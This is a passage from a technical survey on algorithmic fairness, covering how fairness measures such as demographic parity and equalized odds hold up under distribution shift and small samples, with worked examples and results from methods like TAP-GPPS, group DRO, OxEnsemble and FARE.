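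| What changes | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity and equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Features within a group | Can fail | Can fail |
| Base rate within a group | Can fail | Survive |
| Group shares | Survives | Survive |
| Outcomes of people with the same features | Survives | Can fail |

Demographic parity survives concept shift because the classifier receives the same features and makes the same decisions, whatever happens to people afterwards.

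Changed features can break every measure in the table even when the classifier's scores are exactly right. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose probability of repaying is above 50%. Group B has 300 applicants, and a third of them have a 90% probability, a third 60% and a third 30%. The lender approves 200 of the 300 (67%), including 150 of the 180 who would repay (83%). In another region, only 50 of B's applicants have a 90% probability, while 100 have 60% and 150 have 30%. The lender now approves 50% of B and 105 of the 150 good payers (70%). If group A resembled B at first and has not changed, the lender now fails both demographic parity and equal opportunity. (Censored data causes a similar problem.)

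Changes in group shares do less harm. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that selects 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group grows from 10% to 50% of the population, the overall selection rate falls from 76% to 60%, but the gap between the groups stays at 40 points. The change in the overall rate always equals the gap times the change in the group's share. With a gap of 5 points, a 30-point change in the share would move the overall rate by only 1.5 points. A developer who keeps the gap small can therefore promise a stable selection rate without knowing the future mix of groups, as long as nothing changes within them.

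### When one group's base rate falls

A group's selection rate combines its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), weighted by its base rate π:

selection rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in groups A and B, and both groups have a base rate of 0.5. It selects 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 of each group. Then B's base rate falls to 0.3. The table shows the resulting counts for 1,000 people from each group.

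| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Positives selected (80%) | 400 | 400 | 240 |
| Negatives selected (20%) | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| Positives among those selected | 80% | 80% | 63% |

The classifier has not changed and still meets equalized odds, but the ratio of selection rates is now 38/50 = 0.76. That fails the four-fifths rule, which *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes as a screening test from American employment discrimination law. The rule flags a possible problem when the ratio of favourable rates between two groups falls outside about 0.80 to 1.25. In this example, the ratio falls below 0.80 once B's base rate drops below one third.

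A more accurate classifier would drift further, because its selection rate follows the base rate more closely. With a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the same fall in the base rate would cut B's selection rate from 50% to 34%, and the ratio would be 0.68.

### Why equalized odds survives and demographic parity does not

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general result. Suppose the features of each group's positives and negatives are distributed as before. Then a classifier that meets equalized odds or equal opportunity in the original population also meets it in the new one, with no adjustment. A group's true positive rate depends only on its positives, and since their features have the same distribution, the same share of them scores above the threshold. The same argument holds for negatives and the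 false positive rate.

A group's selection rate, by contrast, changes by the change in its base rate times (TPR − FPR). Demographic parity survives only if this product is the same in both groups:

(π′_A − π_A) × (TPR_A − FPR_A) = (π′_B − π_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

where π′ is the new base rate. A useless classifier, whose true and false positive rates are equal, always meets this condition. If a useful classifier separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups, the two base rates must rise or fall by the same number of points.

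Equal positive predictive value (the share of selected people who are truly positive) is also fragile, because a small change in the base rate can change the predictive value a lot when positives are rare. With the 0.8 and 0.2 rates above, a fall in the base rate from 20% to 10% lowers the predictive value from 50% to 31%.

All of this assumes that positive cases look the same as they did in the training data. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) gives two examples of changes in one group's base rate: a new contraceptive pill that affects women but not men, and updated diagnostic criteria that fit one group better. The second change could also break the assumption. If the new criteria counted milder cases, the typical positive case would look healthier than before, and the classifier would probably miss more positive cases.

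### Correcting the thresholds without new outcomes

Some organisations have to meet demographic parity even if base rates change. For them, Asiaee and Aryan propose TAP-GPPS, a three-step correction that doesn't need outcome data from the new population.

1. Estimate each group's new base rate. One way is to run the old classifier on the new population and solve the selection rate formula for π. If the classifier selects 38% of B, then π = (0.38 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. Another way is to guess the base rate, correct the scores to match, take their average as the next guess, and repeat until the guess settles.
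2. Correct each person's score. If p is the old probability of being positive, the new one is w₁p / (w₀ + (w₁ − w₀)p), where w₁ = π′/π and w₀ = (1 − π′)/(1 − π). In the example w₁ is 0.6 and w₀ is 1.4, so an old score of 0.7 becomes 0.5.
3. Choose a threshold for each group so that the selection rates match. Many common rates are possible, and the method picks the one with the lowest estimated error, using the old true and false positive rates and the new base rates.

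Asiaee and Aryan's method needs labelled records from the original population, with each person's group, and unlabelled records from the new one that include both features and group. In their simulations, the gap in selection rates fell below 5 points with about 500 new records per group. Estimates for smaller groups are less reliable because step 1 magnifies chance errors. In the example, the base rate estimate would have a standard error of about 11 points with 50 people from B and about 4 points with 500. A weaker classifier would increase the error, because the formula divides by the difference between the classifier's true and false positive rates.

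In one simulation, two groups had base rates of 30% and 50% in the training data, and these rates were swapped in the target population. The equalized odds gap in the table is the sum of the differences between the groups in true and false positive rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the classifier alone | 82.7% | 0.106 | 0.029 |
| Match selection rates, old scores | 81.0% | 0.023 | 0.149 |
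| TAP-GPPS | 81.0% | 0.020 | 0.152 |
| Choose thresholds using new outcomes | 81.8% | 0.037 | 0.104 |

Matching selection rates on the old scores worked almost as well as the full method, because the correction in step 2 never changes the order of people within a group. Both methods therefore pick the same people at any given selection rate, and the correction only helps in choosing that rate.

Equalized odds had held up under the shift, but repairing demographic parity increased the equalized odds gap fivefold. An organisation that can choose its fairness measure may do better to use equalized odds and leave the classifier unchanged.

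Asiaee and Aryan also tested the method on the Adult income data. In the most extreme case, they changed the base rates of the two sexes to 8% and 45%. The gap in selection rates was 0.216 without adjustment and 0.006 with it. They created the shift by resampling people within each combination of sex and income, which guarantees that the distribution of features within each combination stays the same. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about real shifts where that assumption fails. The method also sets different thresholds by sex or race, which the law may not allow in fields such as credit.

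### Fairness Warnings

A county court considering a risk tool from elsewhere may have no individual records to test it on, but it may know a few averages, such as the mean age of local defendants. Slack and colleagues designed Fairness Warnings for this situation and presented it in the same paper as Fair-MAML. The developers start with a classifier that is fair on its own test data and a yes/no test of fairness, such as the four-fifths rule. They then do the following.

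1. Make a shifted copy of the test data. For each numerical feature, they draw a random number, typically about as large as the feature's standard deviation, and add it to everyone's value. For each yes/no feature, they draw a new proportion of yeses and resample the values to match.
2. Run the classifier on the copy and label the copy fair or unfair.
3. Repeat this many times, then train a simple model to predict the label from the shifts.

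For the simple model, Slack and colleagues used SLIM, which produces a short scoring rule with whole-number points, so that a judge or defence lawyer could calculate the score by hand.

They tested this on COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, with a neural network that predicted whether a defendant would avoid rearrest for two years. The network had an accuracy of 58% and a demographic parity ratio of 0.81, just above the four-fifths line. Of 2,000 shifted copies, 800 were unfair. The scoring rule gave the right answer for 88% of the copies held back for testing, whereas always answering "fair" would be right for about 60%. It used only two of eight features:

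score = 20 × (change in mean number of prior offences) − 2 × (change in mean age)

The rule predicts unfairness if the score is below −1. Slack and colleagues fitted another rule for equal opportunity, which gives 24 points per prior offence instead of 20 and predicts unfairness below −19. The original data had a mean of 3.2 prior offences and a mean age of 34.5. The table shows both scores for three imaginary counties.

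| Mean prior offences | Mean age | Demographic parity score | Equal opportunity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 31.5 | −20 + 6 = −14, warning | −24 + 6 = −18, no warning |
| 3.2 | 37.5 | 0 − 6 = −6, warning | 0 − 6 = −6, no warning |
| 2.2 | 34.5 | −20 + 0 = −20, warning | −24 + 0 = −24, warning |

The demographic parity rule is very sensitive to changes in the population. A county whose defendants were one year older on average would score −2 and get a warning. The network started with almost no margin, so nearly any shift in the wrong direction would put it below the threshold.

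A classifier may be unfair even when the method gives no warning. The method only checks for changes in averages, so it cannot detect, for example, a county with the same mean age but many more teenagers and pensioners. It also models a change in an average by adding the same number to everyone's value. If only the Black defendants in a county were younger, the mean age would fall, but the ratio between groups could change quite differently than if everyone were younger. Slack and colleagues add that a warning can be a false alarm, because other differences in the data may cancel the effect of the shift.

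The rule's 88% accuracy was measured on artificial copies and could be lower on real counties. Simple rules were also less accurate on data about crime in American communities. With a Fair-MAML model, the demographic parity rule was right 71% of the time and the equal opportunity rule 68%, when always answering "fair" would have been right about 62% of the time. A random forest with 200 trees did better (88% and 77%, respectively), but it is too large to work through by hand. Later work, such as *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), aims for fairness audits with guarantees that hold under distribution shift.

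### Chest radiographs from Stanford to Boston

Real-world differences between places rarely fit one kind of shift. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) tested a skin condition classifier on 1,843 cases from Colombia that were not in its training data, and found that fairness did not transfer. The training and Colombian populations had similar proportions of men and women, but they differed in age and in other ways, including how the images related to the diagnoses.

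Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, measured this on a larger scale with existing collections of chest radiographs. No clinic used the models to treat patients. One model was trained on images from Stanford, in California, to identify radiographs that showed no disease. Here a false positive is a sick patient whom the model labels healthy, which could delay treatment. At Stanford, the false positive rates for women and men differed by an insignificant 0.1 points. On images from a Boston hospital, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women than for men.

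The model became worse for both sexes in Boston, but the false positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 for men. Yang and colleagues use a simple identity to separate the causes:

gap at the new site = gap at the old site + change for women − change for men

Almost all of the gap in Boston therefore arose because the move affected women more, so making the model even fairer at Stanford could not have prevented it.

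About 10% of the Stanford images showed no disease, compared with 40% of the Boston ones. If only these base rates had differed, the false positive rates would have stayed the same at a fixed threshold. But Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences in both the images and the base rates for most groups, so the guarantee for equalized odds, though correct, didn't apply here.

They also trained 3,456 models on the Boston images, covering four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients, and tested them on five other collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that ranked patients well in Boston also did so elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the link was positive but weak. The correlation between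 fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, and −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race.

This makes it hard to choose a model before seeing data from the new site. On average, choosing the model whose internal representation of an image contained the least information about the patient's group worked better than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Yang and colleagues also got the best average results with a training method that penalises a model when a second network can guess the group from that representation.

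*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* gives a reason for caution about this approach. If a model's representations have the same overall distribution in both groups, a change in one group's base rate can make the distributions differ again. This doesn't happen if the distributions match separately among positives and among negatives. The method that did best on average across Yang and colleagues' datasets aims for an overall match, so its success there doesn't guarantee that it will work at another hospital. When Yang and colleagues wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require tests on outside data before approving medical AI.

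### The same hospitals, ten years later

The target population can also change over time, even when the classifier is used in the same place. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, using data on American veterans' operations in 2013. They then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023 on almost 1.6 million further operations. Over that period, women's share of the operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%.

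Accuracy was higher for women than for men at the start, and this gap widened for all three outcomes. For pneumonia, accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. Some gaps narrowed, however. The pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men but not for women, which made their reliability more similar for the two sexes.

Davis and colleagues also tried the usual maintenance, recalibrating a model whenever its predicted risks drift away from the real rates in the whole population. Recalibration brought the accuracy gap between the sexes back to near its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for death and made no difference for pneumonia. In the pneumonia model, it improved the predicted risks more for men than for women, which reopened the gap that had been closing. Men had about ten times as many operations as women, so an update based on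 the whole population mostly fits men.

Updating a model with local data does not always help the groups that need it. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* reports that retraining a model of prolonged opioid use for veterans improved its overall ranking of patients, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients and people with other severe illnesses.

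*Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* considers small satellite hospitals that receive a model from a main site but have too few patients to adapt it. It suggests that a model's fairness may change between hospitals as it does over time. A hospital with too few patients to adapt a model will also have few to check it on, and even fewer from any small group.

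## Measuring and enforcing fairness on small samples

In a small sample, chance can hide a real gap between groups or make one appear where none exists. A training method that corrects measured gaps will also correct the false ones.

### How uncertain a measured gap is

The precision of a true positive rate depends on how many positive cases the group has. For the gap between two groups, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

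√( p_A(1 − p_A)/m_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/m_B )

where p is a group's true positive rate and m is its number of positive cases in the test set.

Suppose group A has 200 positive cases, group B has 20, and both true positive rates are near 0.8. The standard error of the gap between them is √(0.0008 + 0.008), or about 0.094, so the 95% interval is the measured gap ± 0.18 (1.96 standard errors). If an auditor measures a gap of 0.1, the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.28, and the auditor cannot tell a real gap of 0.1 from no gap.

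A test this small can show a gap that doesn't exist or miss a real one. If the two true rates were identical, about 29% of tests this size would show a gap of more than 0.1 in either direction. If B's true rate were 0.7, only about one test in six would find a statistically significant difference.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from B. Unlimited data from A would shrink the interval only from ±0.184 to ±0.175. To get it down to ±0.1, the auditor would need about 89 positive cases from B, or about 450 people if B's base rate is 20%. In a few-shot task with five positive cases from each group, the interval would be about ±0.5. Small sample size also limits the precision of fairness estimates from the auxiliary sets that some later methods use.

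### What this does to audits

Auditors often compare a measured gap with a fixed limit, such as 0.1, whatever the size of the group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the limit with a statistical test of whether the gap could be due to chance. Its main measure is the difference between a group's selection rate and everyone else's. The test counts the people selected and not selected, in the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a standard large-sample interval for the gap. Otherwise it draws many sets of rates that are plausible given the counts, calculates the gap for each, and takes the middle 95% of the results. It reports a violation if the interval excludes zero.

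Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. If a classifier rejects 30% of the population, a group of 10 needs at least 6 rejections before the test reports a disadvantage. If it rejects half the population, the group needs 9. If it rejects 90%, the group must have at least 35 members, all of them rejected. (Thirty-five people chosen at random would have a 2.5% chance of all being rejected.)

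Ferrara and colleagues trained models on 20 random splits of the COMPAS and Adult data and audited each model. For one small COMPAS group, a limit of 0.1 on the fairness gap flagged unfairness in about half the splits, while the statistical test found no violation in any of them. For one large Adult group, the gap stayed under 0.1, but the test found it statistically significant.

A "no violation" verdict on the small group is weak evidence of fairness, because a test with little data will usually return it even when a gap exists. In the example with 20 positive cases, the test would miss a true gap of 0.1 about five times in six. An audit report should therefore give the interval along with the verdict.

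### Intersections of groups

Splitting people by several attributes, such as race, sex and age, makes the groups smaller quickly. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* gives the group sizes for five datasets. The last column here is a rough calculation from the formula above, especially for the smallest groups.

| Data | Training examples | Intersecting groups | Average positive examples per group | 95% interval around a rate of 0.8 |
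|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (a tenth of the data) | 4,522 | 228 | 4.9 | ±0.35 |
| COMPAS (a fifth of the data) | 993 | 35 | 14.2 | ±0.21 |
| German credit | 500 | 32 | 10.9 | ±0.24 |
| Taiwan credit | 15,000 | 285 | 11.6 | ±0.23 |
| ACS health coverage | 25,000 | 71 | 103.5 | ±0.08 |

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests a perfectly fair classifier on 32 groups at the 5% level, the expected number of false alarms is 1.6, and with 228 groups it is about 11. Corrections for multiple tests reduce false alarms but make real gaps in small groups harder to detect.

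### Training on a noisy gap

Many fair training methods add a penalty for the gap they measure on the training data. Suppose groups A and B both have a true positive rate of 0.8 in the population, but by chance the classifier finds only 14 of the 20 positive cases from B in the training data. The measured gap is 0.1. Training will lower the threshold for B until 16 of the 20 are classified as positive, which raises B's population rate to about 0.9 and creates a real gap.

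*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this fairness overfitting and proposes a training method called SAFER. For each group, SAFER estimates how large a gap chance could plausibly produce, and it penalises mainly the part of the measured gap above that level. It also applies a very small penalty to every gap, because training otherwise stalls when a gap nears the chance level.

The chance threshold matters on the German credit data, where almost no gap is statistically significant. With SAFER, log loss (a measure of how wrong the predicted probabilities are) stayed near 0.53 as the weight on fairness rose to 20. Without the threshold, it climbed to about 0.69, almost no better than the 0.693 a model would get by giving everyone a probability of 50%.

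That comparison removes one part of SAFER, and an ordinary penalty on squared gaps did much better than the stripped-down version. Among settings that at least halved the statistically significant part of the gaps, the best log loss on German credit was 0.535 for SAFER and 0.536 for the ordinary penalty. On Adult, it was 0.383 for SAFER and 0.411 for the ordinary penalty. SAFER also unavoidably leaves a small group's real gap largely uncorrected when there is too little data to confirm it.

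### OxEnsemble: reusing held-out data

Developers usually enforce fairness on held-out data, but each held-out example is one fewer for training, which hurts small groups most. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2026) avoids part of this loss by training several classifiers, called members, on medical images and holding out different examples from each.

1. A network already trained on everyday photographs converts each image into a list of numbers. All members share this network, and its weights stay fixed.
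2. The developers divide the data so that each member has its own training and held-out parts, with the same mix of groups and labels in each. An example that one member holds out can train another.
3. Each member learns to predict both the disease and the patient's group from the image.
4. On its held-out part, each member combines these two predictions, choosing the weights that give the highest accuracy while meeting a fairness constraint. The constraint might be a true positive rate of at least 70% in every group, or a gap of less than 2 points. Because the member infers the group from the image, nobody has to record it for new patients.
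5. The members vote, and the majority decides. Rystrøm and colleagues use 21 members.

The guarantee is strongest for a minimum true positive rate. It requires that, among each group's positive cases, a majority of any given size is more likely to be right than wrong. Under that condition, the ensemble's vote finds at least as many of the group's positives as the average member does, so if every member meets the minimum, the ensemble does too.

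Rystrøm and colleagues prove that this condition holds when each member's true positive rate is above 50% in every group and the members make independent errors. With independent errors and a rate of 70%, a vote of three members would find 78% of positives and a vote of 21 would find 97%. Real members gain much less from voting because they share a network and many training examples, so they tend to miss the same patients. If their errors were identical, voting would not help at all. Rystrøm and colleagues note that the 50% threshold depends on independence, although some sufficient threshold exists without it. In their tests on two datasets, violations of the condition were large when the true positive rate was below 50% and small when it was above.

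The minimum must also hold on new patients, so developers have to aim higher on the held-out data. To be confident of a rate above k, they need a held-out rate of at least

k + z × √( k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n) )

where m and n are the group's positive cases in the held-out and test data, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With k at 50% and 20 positives in each set, the target is 76%. With 100 in each it is 62%. The approximation needs about 20 positives per group in both sets.

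The guarantee is weaker for equal opportunity. Voting may raise the true positive rate more for one group than for another, so an ensemble can have unequal rates even when each member's rates are equal. If two groups both start at 70% and voting raises them to 75% and 85%, both are better off, but there is now a 10-point gap between them.

Rystrøm and colleagues tested the method on two sets of skin images and one of eye scans for glaucoma. Their main score is the average of the best accuracy available at each minimum true positive rate from 50% to 100%.

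| Method | Fitzpatrick17k (skin type) | HAM10000 (age) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.3% | 65.7% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 57.0% | 69.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, thresholds adjusted by group | 58.9% | 69.2% |
| OxEnsemble | 67.7% | 71.1% |

The gain is large on Fitzpatrick17k and small on HAM10000. OxEnsemble was also compared with a single classifier that used OxonFair, the method each ensemble member uses to enforce fairness. OxEnsemble was 1 to 3 points more accurate on all three datasets. Its fairness violation was smaller on two of them but larger on Fitzpatrick17k, at 0.057 against 0.048.

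These measurements are uncertain because the smallest group in Fitzpatrick17k has only 60 positive cases. A test set with a quarter of the data has about 15 of them, so the interval around a rate of 70% is ±23 percentage points. Averaging three different splits reduces this uncertainty only a little. The difference between 0.057 and 0.048 may well be due to chance, but the 9-point lead in the main score is less likely to be. The approach is only slightly slower to run, at 5.8 milliseconds per image instead of 5.4, but training took nearly four times as long.

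### Choosing whose labels to buy

Records are sometimes plentiful but slow to label; a clinician may need ten minutes for one discharge summary. Active learning lets the algorithm choose which records to label next, and *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to fairness constraints. Its algorithm, FARE, works in rounds and requires everyone's group membership in advance.

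FARE first gets labels for a random batch of records. It then trains ten classifiers under the fairness constraint, each on a copy of the labelled data with about 10% of the labels flipped at random. Records on which the ten disagree are probably near the boundary between yes and no, so their labels are informative. FARE draws half of the next batch mainly from those records and splits the other half equally between the two groups, because the gap between groups is hard to measure when one has few labels. It reweights the examples to correct for this uneven sampling.

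FARE also trains to a stricter limit than the one it has to meet. If the allowed gap is 0.1 and there are n labels, the training limit is 0.1 − 1/√n, which is 0.05 with 400 labels and zero with 100. Below 100 labels, the 1/√n margin is larger than the allowed gap, and Camilleri and colleagues found that no method met the constraint reliably with very few labels. The margin is a rule of thumb. Their theorem would require a margin above 2 even with 10,000 labels if the rarest combination of group and label made up a tenth of them, and no gap can exceed 1.

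They compared FARE with three earlier active learning methods and with random labelling, which used the same constrained training and margin as FARE. The table includes one of those earlier methods, FAL. Each cell gives accuracy followed by the gap in true positive rates, averaged over 100 runs. The allowed gap was 0.1.

| Data | FARE | Random labelling | FAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 83.1%, 0.098 | 82.5%, 0.100 | 83.2%, 0.144 |
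| Bank marketing | 81.5%, 0.042 | 81.3%, 0.047 | 81.3%, 0.047 |
| German credit | 66.8%, 0.097 | 66.6%, 0.104 | 67.2%, 0.124 |
| Adult | 83.6%, 0.065 | 83.1%, 0.068 | 83.2%, 0.102 |
| COMPAS | 64.3%, 0.088 | 64.6%, 0.099 | 66.6%, 0.304 |
| Crime | 95.9%, 0.055 | 95.0%, 0.074 | 95.5%, 0.066 |

On the drug, Adult and crime data, labelling records at random took 1.4 to 2 times as many labels to reach the same accuracy as choosing which records to label. The two methods were much closer on the other datasets. Most of the fairness therefore comes from the constrained training and its margin, while choosing the records modestly reduces the number of labels needed. The averages also obscure failures in individual runs: on the drug data, a standard error of 0.006 over 100 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the gap must have exceeded 0.1 for many individual classifiers.

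Sampling equally from both groups matters most when one group is rare. On synthetic data with a large imbalance, the fairness gap was 0.095 with this step and 0.123 without it. The constraint lowered accuracy considerably on this data. FARE's accuracy was 59%, while FAL reached 90% with a gap of 0.40.

In *FairBED*, Hedman, Alger and colleagues (2026) instead score possible data by how much they expect it to reveal about the outcome, minus a penalty for what it would reveal about the sensitive attribute or its link with the outcome. The penalty alone would favour collecting no data. They report better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than with random collection or standard experimental design. But the method mainly aims for predictions that do not depend on the sensitive attribute when other accepted facts are the same, which need not equalise true positive rates between groups that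 differ in those facts.

### Estimating a gap from unlabelled records

Unlabelled records can also make an audit more precise. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) uses a small labelled sample to learn, within each group, how likely a person is to be positive given the classifier's score, its decision and other facts such as age, and then estimates this probability for each unlabelled record. If the probabilities add up to 200 over everyone in group B and to 160 over those the classifier marked positive, B's estimated true positive rate is 160/200, or 80%.

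The probabilities don't have to be right for each person. Because the model includes the classifier's decision, its errors average out to about zero among the people marked positive and among the rest. In one simulation, an older method that relies on stricter assumptions produced 95% intervals that contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels and less than 40% with 1,000, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

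Gao and Gronsbell audited a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries, using 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. Compared with using the labelled patients alone, their method cut the variance of the estimated gap between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%. This makes the confidence interval about a quarter narrower, so an interval of ±0.18 would become roughly ±0.14. Neither approach found a significant gap. The method requires a random sample of labelled patients, so it would not correct for censored data. With 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, its intervals and those of the other methods were too narrow.

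### Borrowing strength from other groups and places

Another way to steady a small group's estimate is to combine it with estimates for similar groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) found that several estimators of this kind were substantially more accurate than measuring each group separately. In the simplest version, the estimate is

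w × (the group's own rate) + (1 − w) × (the overall rate), where w = t²/(t² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's measured rate, and t is the typical true difference between groups. Suppose t is 0.1, the overall rate is 0.8 and a group's measured rate is 0.7. With 20 positive cases, w is about 0.56 and the estimate is 0.74. With 200 cases, w is 0.93 and the estimate is 0.71.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends this to intersecting groups and to several users of the same model. An estimate for older women, for example, draws on the results for all women and all older people, and the method uses the data to set how much weight to give each. It can also use results from other organisations, which need to share only summary figures for each group.

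Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californian census data and estimated its error rates for groups defined by race, sex and age in 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, their method typically halved the error of the estimates compared with measuring each group separately, and it improved them in 48 of the 50 places. Adding data from just one other place was enough to beat the methods that used only local data.

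The small example shows the drawback, since a measured difference of 0.1 from the overall rate shrank to 0.06. Khodak and colleagues warn that such estimates tend to understate disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is, so they advise auditors to examine the confidence intervals as well.

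## Reweighting, resampling and synthetic examples

A developer whose only dataset has few people from group B can give their examples more weight, sample them more often, or add synthetic ones. None of these methods requires data from related tasks, so a few-shot method is worth the extra trouble only if it works better.

### Importance weighting and its cost

Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by a number that depends on the person's group. In the version that Rolf and colleagues study, the weight for group g is

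w_g = γ_g / α_g

where γ_g and α_g are again the group's shares of the population and of the sample. If B makes up 10% of the population but 1% of the sample, each person from B gets a weight of 10 and each person from A gets about 0.91. Averaged over possible samples, the weighted loss equals the loss in the population. Developers can also give two groups equal total weight, whatever their sizes.

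Weighting makes the average noisier. Suppose 1,000 training examples include 10 people from B, and the developers weight the groups equally. Each person from B then counts as much as 99 people from A. A standard measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,980² / 99,000 ≈ 40

The weighted average is about as precise as a plain average over 40 examples, if individual losses vary equally in both groups. Almost all of the noise comes from B, because its half of the average still depends on 10 people. One wrong label among them affects the average as much as 99 wrong labels in A.

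Rolf and colleagues prove that, when losses vary equally in both groups, unequal weights always give a less precise estimate than an unweighted sample of the same size with the right mix of groups. In the example, that sample would have 500 people from each group and an effective size of 1,000. The developers would have to find 490 more people from B.

Resampling changes which examples the training procedure uses. Upsampling draws people from B more often, so that each batch is about half A and half B. On average this is equivalent to weighting, since it reuses the same 10 people. Subsetting drops people from A until the groups are the same size. Here that leaves 10 people from each group, an effective sample of 20 instead of 40.

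### Minimising the worst group's loss

Importance weights stay fixed however badly the model does on a group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead looks for the model parameters θ that achieve

min_θ max_g R_g(θ)

where R_g(θ) is the average training loss in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give a training algorithm for this.

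1. Give each group an equal weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × the example's loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the example's loss, in proportion to the group's weight.
5. Go back to step 2.

If two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, updating each weight once with η = 0.1 changes the weights to 0.48 and 0.52. Weight keeps shifting towards the group with the higher loss until the model improves on that group.

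Sagawa and colleagues tested this on groups defined by a label and another attribute. In one task, a network had to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so the network could use sex as a shortcut. With ordinary training, it was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate on the worst group.

Group DRO alone also scored 41.1% on the worst group. A network this large can fit every training example, so the training loss is close to zero in every group and the algorithm has little left to correct. Importance weighting has the same weakness, because multiplying a near-zero loss by 99 still gives a near-zero loss. Group DRO worked once Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit, either by stopping training early or by penalising large parameters. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% for group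 DRO and 25.0% for ordinary training.

They then tuned each method separately. On the photographs, worst-group accuracy was 47.8% with ordinary training, 83.3% with upsampling and 88.9% with group DRO. Upsampling and group DRO each lowered average accuracy by two points. In a language task, where a network judged whether one sentence contradicted another, worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with upsampling and 77.7% with group DRO. Upsampling seems to have put too much emphasis on the rarest group in this task, at the expense of the others.

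Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. In a bird photograph task, C = 2 adds 0.27 for the smallest group, which has 56 pictures, and 0.03 for the largest, which has 3,498. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Doubling C improved results for the small groups but worsened them for the large ones.

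### Weighting compared with a better sample

Those tasks contain a misleading shortcut, such as using sex to predict hair colour. Rolf and colleagues tried the methods on the five datasets from their work on allocation, where groups differ in less contrived ways. They used upsampling and group DRO for the two image tasks, and importance weighting for the other three.

Group DRO lowered the groups' losses more than upsampling did. It also reduced the overall loss when the mix of groups was very uneven, for example when older patients made up less than 20% of the skin images. Weighting had little effect on the random forests that predicted income and online certificates, and it made predictions of book ratings worse.

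The largest gains from weighting came at very uneven mixes, and even these were smaller than the gains from sampling a better mix of groups. A developer who can still choose whom to sample should therefore improve the mix first. If group B doesn't need its own rule, a better mix may not help much, and neither will weighting.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a neural network on all the data in the ordinary way. They then replace the last layer, which makes the decision, with one trained on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group.

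This works if the network has already learned the right features but relies on the wrong ones. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to tell water birds from land birds, using pictures in which every water bird was on water and every land bird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when they mixed up the backgrounds and 94% when they put the birds on plain grey ones. The network could therefore recognise the birds, though it had the advantage of earlier training on a large collection of everyday photographs.

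The table shows worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks. The fourth task is to spot toxic online comments, with groups defined by the identities that a comment mentions.

| Method | Birds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Subsetting | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | not reported |
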